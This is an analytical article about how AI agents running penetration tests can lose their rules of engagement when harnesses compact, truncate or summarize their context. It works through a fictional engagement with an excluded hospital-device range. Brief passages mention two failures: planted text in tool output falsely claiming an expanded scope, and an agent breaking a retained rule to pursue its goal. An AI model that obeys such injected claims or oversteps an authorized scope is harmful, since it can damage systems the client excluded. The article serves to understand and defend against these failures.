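# Loss of rules of engagement when AI agents compact their context or summarize their memory

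## What rules of engagement say, and why agents shorten their history

Rules of engagement are the agreed limits of a security test: which systems the testers may attack, which they must leave alone, what methods they may use, when, and on what conditions. AI agents now carry out such tests too. These agents run a language model in a loop, in which the model proposes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command. Over a long test, the output adds up to more text than the model can take in at once, so the software deletes older parts of the record or replaces them with a summary. The limits of the test may be in those older parts. An agent that loses them still has its tools, network access and assignment, so it can continue the test without knowing the limits.

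### What the client and the testers agree on

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a computer system at its owner's request. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2020), which covers tests of US cloud providers, defines it as "a proactive and authorized exercise" to evaluate security. Without the owner's consent, running the same commands would be a crime in most countries, so the legality of a test depends heavily on exactly what the owner agreed to.

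The usual reference on that point is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as Special Publication 800-115. The guide is old but still in use, and GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government template for buying security services, lists it. Testers launch real attacks on live systems, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that these can damage a system or take it offline, and that experience reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

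A penetration test can be divided into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The testers and the client agree on the rules during planning. A successful attack on one machine often opens the way to others, which sends the testers back to discovery. They therefore have to decide repeatedly whether they may touch a given machine, possibly weeks after anyone last discussed the rules.

The core of the document, which both sides sign, is a list of systems. Scarfone and colleagues ask for the addresses or address ranges that the testers may examine, and for an exclusion list that identifies each system by address and preferably by name. Their example of an excluded system is a payroll database that the organization considers too critical for a particular type of test. The document also describes the permitted methods in some detail. If the testers may crack passwords, for example, it should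 state how they will obtain them. Prohibitions, such as a ban on creating or changing files, should be explicit "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". Much of the rest is logistics: working hours, the machines from which the attacks will come, the people to call, and what to do if the testers cause an incident or run into a real intruder, including who may let the test resume.

Under the NIST definition, the document also gives the team authority to carry out the activities it describes without asking again, including some that the organization's policies normally forbid. Anyone who wants to depart from it needs specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend that testers reread the rules periodically during the test, particularly when they are exploiting weaknesses. A human team can easily do this, but an agent that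 has lost the text may have no cue that there is anything to reread.

Some rules permit an action but limit how it is done. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, the working rules of a security firm, allow password spraying (trying a few common passwords against many accounts) at no more than one attempt per account per hour. SpecterOps' *Tracking hostnames and IP addresses in-scope for the project* describes software for human test teams in which a list of hosts can be marked "Disallowed", meaning testers must not touch them, or "Requires Caution", meaning testers may proceed gently.

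Rules also change during a test. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a standard that practising testers wrote, recommends fixed start and end dates and a contract under which extra work begins only after both sides sign a statement of that work. It also says that a client cannot give permission on behalf of the company that hosts its servers, so the testers have to ask that company too.

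The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a software security foundation, was written with AI agents in mind, unlike the NIST and PTES documents. Its requirements include validating the rules of engagement, handling time limits and time zones, keeping hard deny lists for critical systems and checking scope before each action. The standard is at version 0.1.0, and OWASP does not certify platforms against it, though a platform's makers may do their own assessment. Hinotoi-agent (2026), a contributor to the project, added an optional template for rules of engagement in YAML, JSON and XML, so an agent's software can receive the rules as structured data as well as prose in a prompt.

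### A fictional engagement

Suppose that a health-care company hires a firm to test its internal network, and the firm uses an agent. The rules are these:

- Targets: 10.20.0.0/16, meaning every address that begins with 10.20, or 65,536 addresses.
- Exclusion: 10.20.8.0/24, the 256 addresses that begin with 10.20.8, which hold hospital devices.
- Authorization caveat: no password guessing on live accounts without the client's approval.
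- Mid-test change: one extra host, 10.30.4.17, allowed until Friday.

The second rule excludes 10.20.8.14, which is inside the target range set by the first. A reader who has only the first rule would correctly conclude from that text that 10.20.8.14 is an authorized target. Losing the extra host would do much less harm, because the agent would only leave one machine untested. In general, a test becomes narrower when the agent loses a permission and wider when it loses a limit. The mid-test change includes both a permission and a limit, its expiry, in one sentence.

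### What the model sees

A language model handles text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. A short common word is usually one token, while an IP address takes several. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process in one call. The model keeps no record from one call to the next. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tools and creates the appearance of memory by assembling the text for every call.

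That text includes the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built or configured the agent. User messages come from the person directing the agent. Tool results are the output of commands, such as the listing from a network scan. The model's earlier replies sit between these messages and results. *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. Its system prompt contains the task and general guidelines for penetration testing. The model answers with a command and its reasoning, the harness runs the command in an isolated Linux environment, and the terminal output is added to the end of the chat history.

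Tool results differ from the other parts in authority as well as size. They contain text from the system under test, and BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that hostile instructions in such text can manipulate the agent. A line saying that the client has extended the scope is an instruction if the operator typed it, but only a claim, and possibly a trap, if it came from a web page on the target network. A summary that merges the two kinds of text can lose that distinction.

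In the fictional engagement, the operator can put the first three rules in the system prompt or the opening user message. The permission for the extra host comes partway through the test, so unless somebody edits the system prompt then, it arrives as an ordinary user message, with days of scan output before it and more after it.

### Why long tasks outgrow the window

Every step of the loop makes the history longer. A scanner that printed a twenty-token line for each address in 10.20.0.0/16 would produce about 1.3 million tokens. Real scans are smaller because most addresses do not answer, but a test involves many scans, along with failed attempts, error messages and file contents.

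An experiment by Vangeli and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly an agent's history grows. They ran an agent on eleven challenges, each with a single target machine, and set the harness to pass the work to a fresh copy of the agent whenever the history exceeded 30,000 tokens. Over two runs, or 22 attempts averaging 177 steps, the history crossed that threshold 38 times. They deliberately set the threshold far below the 400,000-token window of the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex mini. But a company network has far more than one machine, so testing one would probably produce a longer history.

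Another reason to shorten the history, besides the hard limit, is what Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot": the more tokens the window holds, the less accurately a model recalls any one of them. The article attributes this partly to the models' architecture, which relates every token to every other. That makes n² pairs for n tokens, so a history of 200,000 tokens involves four times as many pairs as one of 100,000. Anthropic adds in a guide for developers that an agent may therefore get less out of each token well before it reaches the limit. Vangeli and colleagues cite studies that put the start of this decline between 10,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model, though they suspect that their own model, built for long contexts, is less affected.

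Cost is also a reason to shorten the history. The harness sends the history again with every call, so if each step adds k tokens, the model processes k·m(m+1)/2 tokens in total over m steps. With 1,000 tokens per step and 200 steps, the final history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 20 million. Providers often charge less for text that repeats from call to call, which reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it. In the experiment by Vangeli and colleagues, handing over to fresh agents cut the average cost of a challenge from $1.02 to $0.69. Success per run rose from three of eleven challenges to four, but that difference is too small to draw conclusions from, and each version solved five across both runs.

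Developers therefore have good reasons to shorten an agent's history even when it would still fit, and larger windows will probably not end the practice. But shortening can lose information the agent needs. In the successful attempts, agents that worked in relay took about 20 more steps than the others, which Vangeli and colleagues attribute to information lost at the handover. Compaction replaces older history with a shorter substitute, usually a summary that a model writes. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".

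An exclusion fits that description well. It takes up one line, and while the agent is working on machines in 10.20.1.0/24, the excluded hospital range has no bearing on any finding, open problem or next step, so a summary of progress has no obvious place for it. By the time the agent reaches the hospital range, 10.20.8.0/24, and the exclusion matters, the line may no longer be in its context.

### Four things that can happen to a rule

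When a harness shortens the history, each rule in it ends up kept, deleted, weakened or reversed. A rule is kept if, whatever its new wording, the agent must still treat every action as the original required, whether that means going ahead, refraining or asking first. A rule is deleted if the shortened text leaves no guidance on the actions it covered. A rule is weakened if it remains in some form but has lost force, coverage or a condition, so that some actions the original forbade now seem allowed or left to the agent's judgment. A rule is reversed if the shortened text allows what the original forbade, or forbids what it allowed.

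| Outcome | Hospital devices | Password guessing | Extra host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | "10.20.8.0/24 is off limits" | "No guessing on live accounts unless the client approves" | "10.30.4.17 in scope until Friday" |
| Deleted | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Weakened | "Take care around 10.20.8.0/24" | "Avoid heavy guessing on live accounts" | "10.30.4.17 in scope" |
| Reversed | "10.20.8.0/24 in scope, still to be tested" | "Client has approved guessing on live accounts" | "10.30.4.17 in scope from Friday" |

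The weakened version of the first rule is the slip from "Disallowed" to "Requires Caution". It is arguably harder to catch than a deletion, because someone who searches the summary for 10.20.8.0/24 will still find it, as they would in the reversed version. The last column shows how small the changes in wording can be. Dropping two words makes a permission for a few days permanent, and changing one word moves the whole period to the wrong side of Friday.

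A summary can also make a rule stricter, for instance by turning the caveat into a ban on all password guessing. This error doesn't lead the agent to exceed its authorization, but it makes the client's test less thorough.

### Retention and compliance

Retention is whether a rule is still present, with its meaning unchanged, in the model's input. Compliance is whether the agent's actions obey the rule. Retention ought to help compliance, but neither proves the other.

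An agent can break a rule that is still in its context window, and better summaries would not prevent this. With context rot, an exclusion is in the window among a few hundred thousand other tokens but fails to influence the choice of the next target. A model may also weigh the rule against its goal and break the rule anyway.

An agent can also comply with a rule it has lost, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the exclusion vanished on the first day and the agent then attacked 50 addresses picked at random from the target range. One address in every 256 belongs to a hospital device, so the chance of missing them all is (255/256)^50, or about 82%. The log would then contain no violations, but this would be no evidence that the rule had survived. Real agents instead follow up on whatever looks interesting in a scan, which may well include old medical equipment. Even without the rule in its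 context window, an agent might avoid a machine whose name suggests an infusion pump, out of general caution. A firewall that drops the agent's traffic to 10.20.8.0/24 would also keep the devices safe, whether or not the model had retained the rule.

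## How agents shorten their history, step by step

A harness can shorten an agent's history by deleting the oldest messages, blanking out old command output, or having a model write a summary. Products often combine these methods. What happens to a rule depends on where it is in the history. The harness may shorten only the text it sends to the model and keep the full record elsewhere. *Compaction* describes this arrangement in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models and agents. A rule excluding a target can therefore appear in the log even if it was no longer in the model's context when the model chose a target.

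Suppose the operator of the fictional engagement typed the first three rules, including the exclusion of the hospital range 10.20.8.0/24, into the opening user message. The operator then gave permission for the extra host in a message halfway through the history.

### Truncation

Truncation shortens the history without using a model. When a token limit triggers it, it removes the beginning of the message list and leaves the rest unchanged.

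```
while tokens(system_prompt + history + new_message) > limit:
    delete the oldest message in history
send system_prompt + history + new_message to the model
```

When a session with the language model built into Google's Chrome browser overflows, the browser silently discards old conversation. Chrome for Developers' *Session compacting with the Prompt API* therefore advises web developers to watch for the overflow event. If a new prompt wouldn't fit even with the whole earlier conversation gone, the call fails and the browser removes nothing.

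In the fictional engagement, the opening message is the oldest, so plain truncation deletes it first. The agent loses the target range, the exclusion and the password caveat all at once. It can easily reconstruct the target range from its recent commands and their output, which are full of addresses that begin with 10.20. It can't reconstruct the exclusion this way. If the agent has obeyed the exclusion, it has never touched the excluded systems, so the recent history contains almost no evidence of them.

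Inspect also has a gentler method called trimming. By default, it starts when the input reaches 90% of the context window and keeps 80% of the conversation's messages, dropping the oldest. It always keeps the system messages and the original input, so the first three rules stay word for word, but the permission for the extra host can be dropped. If the conversation holds 200 messages each time trimming starts, each round removes 40. A message in position 100 moves to position 60, then to 20, and is removed in the third round.

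That loss matters little. But if the client had used the later message to exclude another hospital range, trimming would have deleted the exclusion and kept the opening message, which still listed that range as a target. Protecting the start of a conversation preserves the original rules but can lose restrictions the client added later.

Truncation does have one advantage for rules: it never rewords them. Each message is either there in full or gone.

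### Tool-result clearing

Tool output makes up most of a typical agent's history. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) report that it accounts for about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs. A harness can therefore save a lot of space by removing only old tool output.

Anthropic's *Context editing* documents this method for the Claude API, which developers' programs use to call Anthropic's models. By default, the API starts applying it when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The API keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder, so that the model can detect the removal.

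```
if tokens(context) > 100,000:
    for each tool result except the latest 3:
        replace its text with a placeholder
send context to the model
```

Developers can change both numbers. They can also set a minimum amount to clear, because each clearing changes the start of the prompt and loses the discount for text repeated from call to call. Inspect has a similar method that removes the model's older reasoning first and then the older tool results, again keeping the latest three.

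This operation leaves all four rules in the fictional engagement exactly as the operator typed them, since none of them is a tool result. But if the firm keeps its rules in a file, as Hinotoi-agent's optional template for the OWASP standard is meant to allow, the opening message might only tell the agent to read `scope.yaml` and follow it. The harness treats the contents of that file as a tool result, like any scan listing. Once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and the agent has made three more tool calls, the API replaces the rules with a placeholder. It would also replace a change of scope that the agent fetched from the client's ticket system.

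By default the API clears tool results but keeps the calls that produced them, so the model can still see that it opened `scope.yaml` and can open it again, though the harness does not make it do so. If the developer has chosen to clear the calls too, the model loses that reminder. The agent's own remarks may also help. Clearing tool results does not remove a comment such as "skipping 10.20.8.0/24, excluded", because it is ordinary model text. In Inspect, however, the earlier phase could remove a remark that the model made only in its reasoning.

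A developer can exempt a tool from clearing by naming it. The exemption covers everything the tool returns, so exempting a general file reader would keep the rules along with every long configuration file the agent opened.

### Summarization

Agents usually compact their context by summarizing it. The model receives the conversation so far plus an instruction to summarize it, then writes a summary that replaces the conversation.

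```
if tokens(context) > 150,000:
    summary = model(context + summary_prompt)
    history = [summary]
send system_prompt + history to the model
```

That number is the default trigger in Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents the Claude API as of May 2026; developers can set it as low as 50,000 tokens. When a request exceeds the trigger, the API has the model write a summary, puts it in a special block, and continues the response from there. On later requests, it drops every message before that block. This all happens within an ordinary request, so the agent can go on to its next command before anyone reads the summary. Developers can set the API to pause after the summary so that they can add messages back.

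Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, from November 2026, recommends a newer version, on-demand compaction, wherever it is available. The developer's application decides when to ask for a summary. The API returns a block, and the application puts it at the front of the conversation in place of the messages it covers. The application can leave the last few turns out of the summary so that the model still gets them word for word. It can also request the summary in the background while the agent keeps working. An operator's message that arrives in the meantime is not in the summary, so the application has to keep that message when it swaps the block in.

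*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), on Anthropic's developer site, gives an example in which an agent handles five customer support tickets. The example has since been updated for the on-demand version of compaction. Whenever the input exceeds 5,000 tokens, a deliberately low threshold, the program lets any pending tool calls finish, then sends the model the same system prompt, tools and messages with a request to summarize. It replaces the entire message list with the summary. This happened twice, each time reducing 15 messages to one block. The run used 75,083 tokens, compared with 113,507 without compaction, but the tickets differed between the runs, so the 34% saving is approximate. Navid reports that the summaries kept ticket numbers, priorities and outcomes but lost the full text of reference articles and draft replies.

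If the fictional engagement runs on the Claude API with these defaults, the opening message disappears at the first compaction, and the agent keeps only the rules that the summary restates. (Rules in the system prompt are safer, because the harness sends that prompt again with every call.) After the agent finishes the first seven blocks of addresses, a summary might read: "Tested 10.20.1.0/24 through 10.20.7.0/24. Found 43 live hosts and an outdated web server at 10.20.3.9. Next: continue through the rest of 10.20.0.0/16." This is an accurate and useful progress report, but it leaves out the rules, and following its next step would take the agent into the hospital range.

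#### Summaries that leave the user's words in place

Other harnesses summarize less of the conversation. Inspect keeps the system messages and the original input and summarizes only what comes after them. The first three rules would therefore remain in full, and the agent would rely on the summary only for the extra host.

When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts its context, it carries the user's messages forward separately from the summary. In an early implementation, users had to start compaction with a command, and the summary became the new input (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A later version, based on the code change *feat: context compaction*, stopped when the context window became too full, asked the model for a summary, and restarted from a text that combined the summary with all the user's previous messages.

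sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, traced a more recent version through the published source code. Codex adds the summary prompt to the history as a new user message and takes the model's reply as the summary. It then collects the user's own messages, starting with the latest, until they total 20,000 tokens. The new history consists of those messages in their original order, followed by the summary.

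The four rules of the fictional engagement take up perhaps 100 tokens, so they would normally fit. But recent messages take priority under the cap. If the operator later pasted in a 20,000-token inventory of the client's machines, it could use up the whole allowance and push out the opening message, which contains the exclusion. The exclusion would then survive only if the summary included it. If the history is too long even for the summary request, Codex truncates it by deleting the oldest items one at a time until the request fits, so their contents never reach the summarizing model.

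Codex stores the summary as a user message, with a preface that attributes it to another model. A message's role determines its priority, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order as system, developer, user and assistant. If the summary repeated a web page's claim about the scope without naming the source, the model would receive that claim with the priority of a user message. The preface may limit the damage, but it identifies only who wrote the summary, not where each statement in it came from.

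This procedure applies only when Codex runs on another provider's model. With OpenAI's models, Codex sends the history to an OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. Inspect's recommended setting likewise uses the model provider's own compaction if available and a written summary otherwise, so switching models can change the method even if the agent's settings stay the same.

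#### When it starts

| Method | Default trigger |
|---|---|
| Claude API, tool-result clearing | 100,000 tokens |
| Claude API, threshold compaction | 150,000 tokens |
| Claude API, on-demand compaction | The application's request |
| Claude SDK, compaction on the developer's side | 100,000 tokens |
| Inspect, all methods | 90% of the context window |
| Codex | 90% of the context window |
| Docker Agent | 90% of the context window |

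The SDK is Anthropic's code library for developers. Its version of compaction runs in the developer's own program, though Anthropic generally prefers the versions that run on its servers. The Codex figure comes from sam-saffron-jarvis, who adds that users can lower the threshold but not raise it. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* confirms that the setting exists and that Codex uses a default for each model if the user doesn't set it. The last row is from Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the manual for another agent harness.

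At 1,000 tokens per step, an agent reaches 150,000 tokens after about 150 steps. A summary takes up only a few thousand tokens, so the next compaction comes nearly 150 steps later. A test of 3,000 steps would involve about 20 compactions. Agents can also compact earlier than a model's advertised window suggests. In the forum thread *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported from session logs that it compacted after about 220,000 to 260,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the window. The longest sessions went through four to seven compactions each. This is one person's data, but it suggests that even a model with a million-token window may summarize its instructions several times in one job.

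### What the default prompts ask for

When an agent keeps a rule only if the summary includes it, the wording of the summary prompt matters. Developers can usually replace the default prompt, but many agents presumably use it.

| Default prompt | What it asks for | Where a client's limits would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, threshold compaction (May 2026) | State, next steps, learnings, and anything else helpful | Only under "anything helpful" |
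| Claude SDK (November 2026) | Task overview, current state, discoveries, next steps, context to preserve | Constraints the user specified, under task overview |
| Inspect (May 2026) | The same five headings | Task overview or context to preserve |
| Codex (July 2025) | Objective, the user's key instructions or design decisions, code actions, important variables | Key instructions |
| Codex (March 2026) | Progress and decisions, important context, constraints or user preferences, remaining work, critical data | Constraints |

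The Claude API's prompt is the least specific. Under it, the summary should provide continuity so that the model can make further progress on the task. A model could well include an exclusion because it seems helpful, but no item in the prompt requires one. The SDK's prompt is more than twice as long and lists constraints among the things to include. It also lists any promises made to the user, where "I will ask before guessing passwords" would naturally fit. Its closing advice is to include whatever would prevent duplicate work or repeated mistakes, which doesn't cover attacking a forbidden machine for the first time.

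The current Codex wording comes from sam-saffron-jarvis's reading of the source code, and *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a separate Chinese-language analysis, reproduces the same prompt. The older wording comes from *SUMMARY.md* in aibrahim-oai (2025), the change that first gave Codex a compaction command. The older prompt explicitly called for the user's instructions, while the newer one mentions constraints and preferences instead. The July version cleared all earlier context, so the summary had to include the instructions. Codex later began carrying the user's messages forward automatically, which made it less necessary to repeat them in the summary and may explain the change. Rules that the agent read from a file are not carried forward this way, so whether they are included in the summary still depends on the word "constraints".

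The word "constraint" is also ambiguous. In programming, it often means a technical limit, such as a required language version or a memory cap, and a model summarizing a coding session would probably read it that way. None of the five prompts mentions permissions, prohibitions or expiry dates, and none instructs the model to copy a rule exactly or record who stated it. The prompts are general-purpose and written mainly to let an agent resume its work. Anthropic tells developers to write their own prompt if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Its SDK documentation lists tasks that require precise recall of early conversation details as less suitable for compaction, and following rules of engagement is such a task.

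Navid's example gives limited evidence of what a default prompt preserves. The opening message gave the support agent five rules: handle the tickets one at a time, complete all seven steps for each, continue until the queue is empty, expect five tickets, and be thorough but efficient. After two compactions, the summary had lost only the last rule. This is a good result, but the other four describe what the agent should do next, which any progress summary has to include. None of the five was a prohibition, so the example doesn't show whether the prompt preserves prohibitions, which matter most in a security test.

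### Clearing compared with summarization

Summarization requires an extra model call and can distort what it keeps. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether its benefits justify these drawbacks on programming tasks. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. They used three models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"), for a total of five configurations, and allowed up to 250 turns per problem.

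Each configuration ran in three ways. The raw agent kept its whole history. Under observation masking, a form of tool-result clearing, the agent kept all its reasoning and commands, but the harness replaced all except the latest ten tool results with placeholders. Under summarization, once 31 turns had built up, the harness had a model summarize the oldest 21 and left the last ten unchanged. Later summaries incorporated earlier ones.

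| Model | Raw agent | Masking | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

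Each cell shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem. Both methods cut costs by roughly half in four of the five configurations, and masking was the cheapest option in four. Most of the differences in solve rate are too small to mean much, since each figure has a margin of error of three to four points. The exception is Gemini with thinking, which solved significantly fewer problems under either method than with its full history, and did worst with summaries. On these tasks, summarization had no consistent advantage over blanking out old results.

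The summary calls accounted for part of the extra cost, and made up as much as 7.2% of the total. Lindenbauer and colleagues also found that agents with summaries tended to work longer. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 turns per problem with summaries and 44 with masking. They suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. If the same happened in a security test, an agent would rely on a faulty summary for more steps.

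The models date from 2025, and the authors caution that programming tools produce unusually long output, which favours masking. The best settings also varied between harnesses. On OpenHands, another coding agent, masking performed badly with a window of ten results and matched summarization only after the authors tuned the window. Security tools also produce long output, so the cost advantage may well extend to penetration testing, though the experiment did not test this.

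The experiment doesn't show whether either method preserves a prohibition, because both left the system prompt and the opening user message untouched, and the score recorded only whether the agent fixed the bug. It does show that masking is cheap and does little harm to bug fixing.

The definitions show which rules are at risk. Masking keeps everything the user typed, however old, but removes anything the agent read from a file once ten newer results have come in. If the agent opens `scope.yaml` in turn 1, the model last sees the exclusion in turn 11. Under summarization, the file stays in full view until 31 turns have accumulated, and after that the exclusion survives only if the summary includes it. A developer who switches from summarization to masking to save money would therefore lose file-based rules sooner and with more certainty. Rules the user typed become safer if the old method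 also summarized user messages, as the Claude API's does.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried combining the two methods on 50 of the problems. They masked old results from the start and summarized only after 53 turns, which cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarization alone. They gave the summarizing model the original, unmasked history. In a security test run this way, the exclusion in `scope.yaml` would be missing from the agent's context from turn 12 through turn 53. It could then reappear in the summary, but the agent would already have chosen its targets without it for 42 turns. If the harness summarized the masked history instead, the summarizing model would receive only a placeholder in place of the rules.

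## Which instructions come back after compaction

After compaction, the model's next input contains text the harness left unchanged, text it reloaded from disk, and a summary of the rest. So whether the agent still has the exclusion of 10.20.8.0/24 depends heavily on where the operator wrote it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect of a rule's location by giving three models the same rules through four channels, compacting the history, and then asking for something the rules forbade. The rules were the kind a company makes for itself, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside its domain or a limit on purchases. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised the share of runs that broke the rule by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry, and by 33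 when it was the output of a tool.

The zero is nearly guaranteed by the test's design, since compaction left the system message unchanged. It mostly shows that these models obey such a rule as long as it stays in their context. The other three figures come from three models and five tasks, so I would not read much into their order. Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries, which makes losses more likely. Still, the gap between zero and the rest is large. Rules of engagement also resemble the rules in this test, because a model would not have learned from its training that 10.20.8.0/24 is off limits.

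You can't tell from the name of a storage location whether instructions kept there will come back after compaction. Chen's harness compacted memory entries along with the conversation, while some products reload them from disk.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run any command in a terminal, so a firm could use it for the fictional engagement. The table combines Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 with two slightly older Anthropic pages on the system prompt, *Explore the context window* and *Steering Claude Code* (2026).

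| Where the exclusion is | What Claude Code does at compaction | When the exclusion is missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Leaves it unchanged | Never, until the next launch |
| Project instruction file | Reads it from disk again | Only if someone removed it from the file |
| Folder-specific rule | Summarizes it with the conversation | Until the agent opens a matching file, unless the summary has it |
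| Skill file | Restores the first 5,000 tokens, up to 25,000 for all skills | If it comes later in the file, or newer skills use up the total |
| Opening user message | Summarizes it | If the summary omits it |
| Later user message | Summarizes it | If the summary omits it |
| File read by a tool | Re-reads up to five files, most recently modified first | If five others are newer, or the file exceeds 5,000 tokens, unless the summary has it |

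An operator can add text to the system prompt with a launch option. The option applies only to that launch, so a script that restarts the agent has to pass it again.

The project instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, sits in the project's main folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads this file from disk after each compaction and puts it back into the session, so the operator's exact wording returns however many times the agent compacts. The model receives the file as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow it strictly.

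`CLAUDE.md` can also import other files. If it contains the line `@scope.yaml`, Claude Code loads that file's contents too. If it instead contains the sentence "Read scope.yaml before you start", only that sentence is certain to come back after compaction, and the file's contents return only if the model opens it again. The two versions would behave alike at the start of a test, so an operator might not notice the difference until after the first compaction.

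#### Rules tied to a folder

Claude Code loads some instructions only when the agent reads or edits a file they apply to. These instructions can be in a subfolder's `CLAUDE.md` or in a rule file that lists the paths it applies to. Claude Code adds them to the message history, and compaction replaces that history, including the instructions, with a summary. They come back the next time the agent opens a matching file.

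Tying a rule to files makes sense for programming, because a rule about database code returns when the agent opens database code. It suits a network test badly, because the rule loads when the agent opens a file on its own machine, while the exclusion concerns an address on somebody else's network. Suppose the firm keeps a folder of notes for each block of addresses and ties the exclusion to the folder for 10.20.8.0/24. A command that scans 10.20.8.14 opens no file in that folder, so the rule doesn't load. An agent that obeys the exclusion may never have a reason to open the folder.

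The length of such a file can also be a problem, because with a 200,000-token window, Claude Code loads only the first 40,000 characters, followed by an instruction for the model to read the rest.

#### Skills

A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of job. It enters the conversation when the user or the model invokes it. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, after compaction Claude Code attaches the latest copy of each invoked skill after the summary, but keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each. If the firm wrote an 8,000-token skill for penetration tests and listed the excluded systems in an appendix at the end, Claude Code would drop the last 3,000 tokens, including the appendix.

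All the restored skills share 25,000 tokens, which Claude Code fills starting with the most recently invoked skill. Suppose the agent invokes the skill with the rules of engagement on the first morning, then one each for scanning, web applications, password storage, cloud accounts and reporting. If each of those five is at least 5,000 tokens long, they use up the space and the skill with the rules drops out entirely. That skill is the oldest because the agent needed it first, and nothing in the agent's daily work requires invoking it again.

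### A scope document that the agent reads once

Many firms would probably keep the scope in an ordinary file and have the agent read it at the start. Claude Code has a feature that could help: according to Anthropic, right after compaction it re-reads up to five files the agent has read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified.

Suppose `scope.yaml` dates from the week before the test. The agent reads it once and never edits it. It then writes five files of its own: `hosts.txt`, `ports.csv`, `notes.md`, `findings.md` and a small script to check certificates. All five are newer than `scope.yaml`, so when the conversation compacts, Claude Code restores them and leaves out `scope.yaml`.

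`scope.yaml` is among the five if fewer than five other files that the agent has read or edited were modified after it, and is left out otherwise. Unless someone edits `scope.yaml` or the agent deletes files, the number of such files can only grow, so once the document drops out of this selection, it stays out for the rest of the session. In a test where the agent saves its scan results to disk, the number could reach five within the first hour.

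Restoring the most recently changed files first makes sense for a programmer, who usually wants those files. But it also means that if the client adds a host on Wednesday and the operator updates `scope.yaml`, that file becomes the newest and is restored first at the next compaction. A scope file that never changes is more likely to be lost.

Even when Claude Code selects a file to restore, it restores only the path if the file is over 5,000 tokens, or about 250 lines at 20 tokens per line. A client's list of 300 excluded machines, with names and addresses, would take around 6,000 tokens, so the model's context would contain only the path to a file called `scope.yaml`. The model can open the file again, as it can after tool-result clearing, but nothing forces it to do so before the next scan.

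### Codex and the most recent 20,000 tokens

Codex's local method, which it uses for models from other providers, keeps the user's latest messages up to the 20,000-token cap that sam-saffron-jarvis found. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) reports the same cap and adds that Codex discards the model's earlier replies, tool results and the contents of files it has read. Vaughan describes the cap as applying to OpenAI's own models as well, whereas sam-saffron-jarvis found it only in the local method.

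The project instruction file, which Codex calls `AGENTS.md`, doesn't count toward this allowance. According to another article by Vaughan (2026), Codex reads the file from disk on every turn and never includes it in the history that it compacts. An exclusion written there therefore doesn't take space from the user's messages.

An exclusion in the opening message does compete, and it is the last to get a place. Suppose the brief takes 1,500 tokens and contains the target range, the exclusion and the password caveat. The operator then sends five more messages before the first compaction:

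| Message, latest first | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue with the next block" | 50 | 50 |
| Minutes of a call with the client | 3,900 | 3,950 |
| Firewall configuration | 7,000 | 10,950 |
| Permission for 10.30.4.17 until Friday | 50 | 11,000 |
| Inventory of the client's machines | 8,000 | 19,000 |
| Opening brief | 1,500 | 20,500 |

The later messages take up 19,000 tokens of the 20,000-token cap, which leaves room for only 1,000 of the brief's 1,500 tokens. Sam-saffron-jarvis's analysis gives the cap but does not cover what Codex does with a message that only partly fits, which matters a good deal for a scope document.

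If Codex omits the whole brief, the agent loses all three original rules but keeps the permission for the extra host word for word. If Codex keeps the first 1,000 tokens, what survives depends on the order of the brief. Most people would list the targets before the exclusions, so the agent could keep the explicit authorization for 10.20.0.0/16 but lose any mention of the hospital range. This is arguably worse than losing the whole brief, because an agent with no stated scope at least has a reason to ask for one. Keeping the last 1,000 tokens would probably preserve the exclusion but lose the target range.

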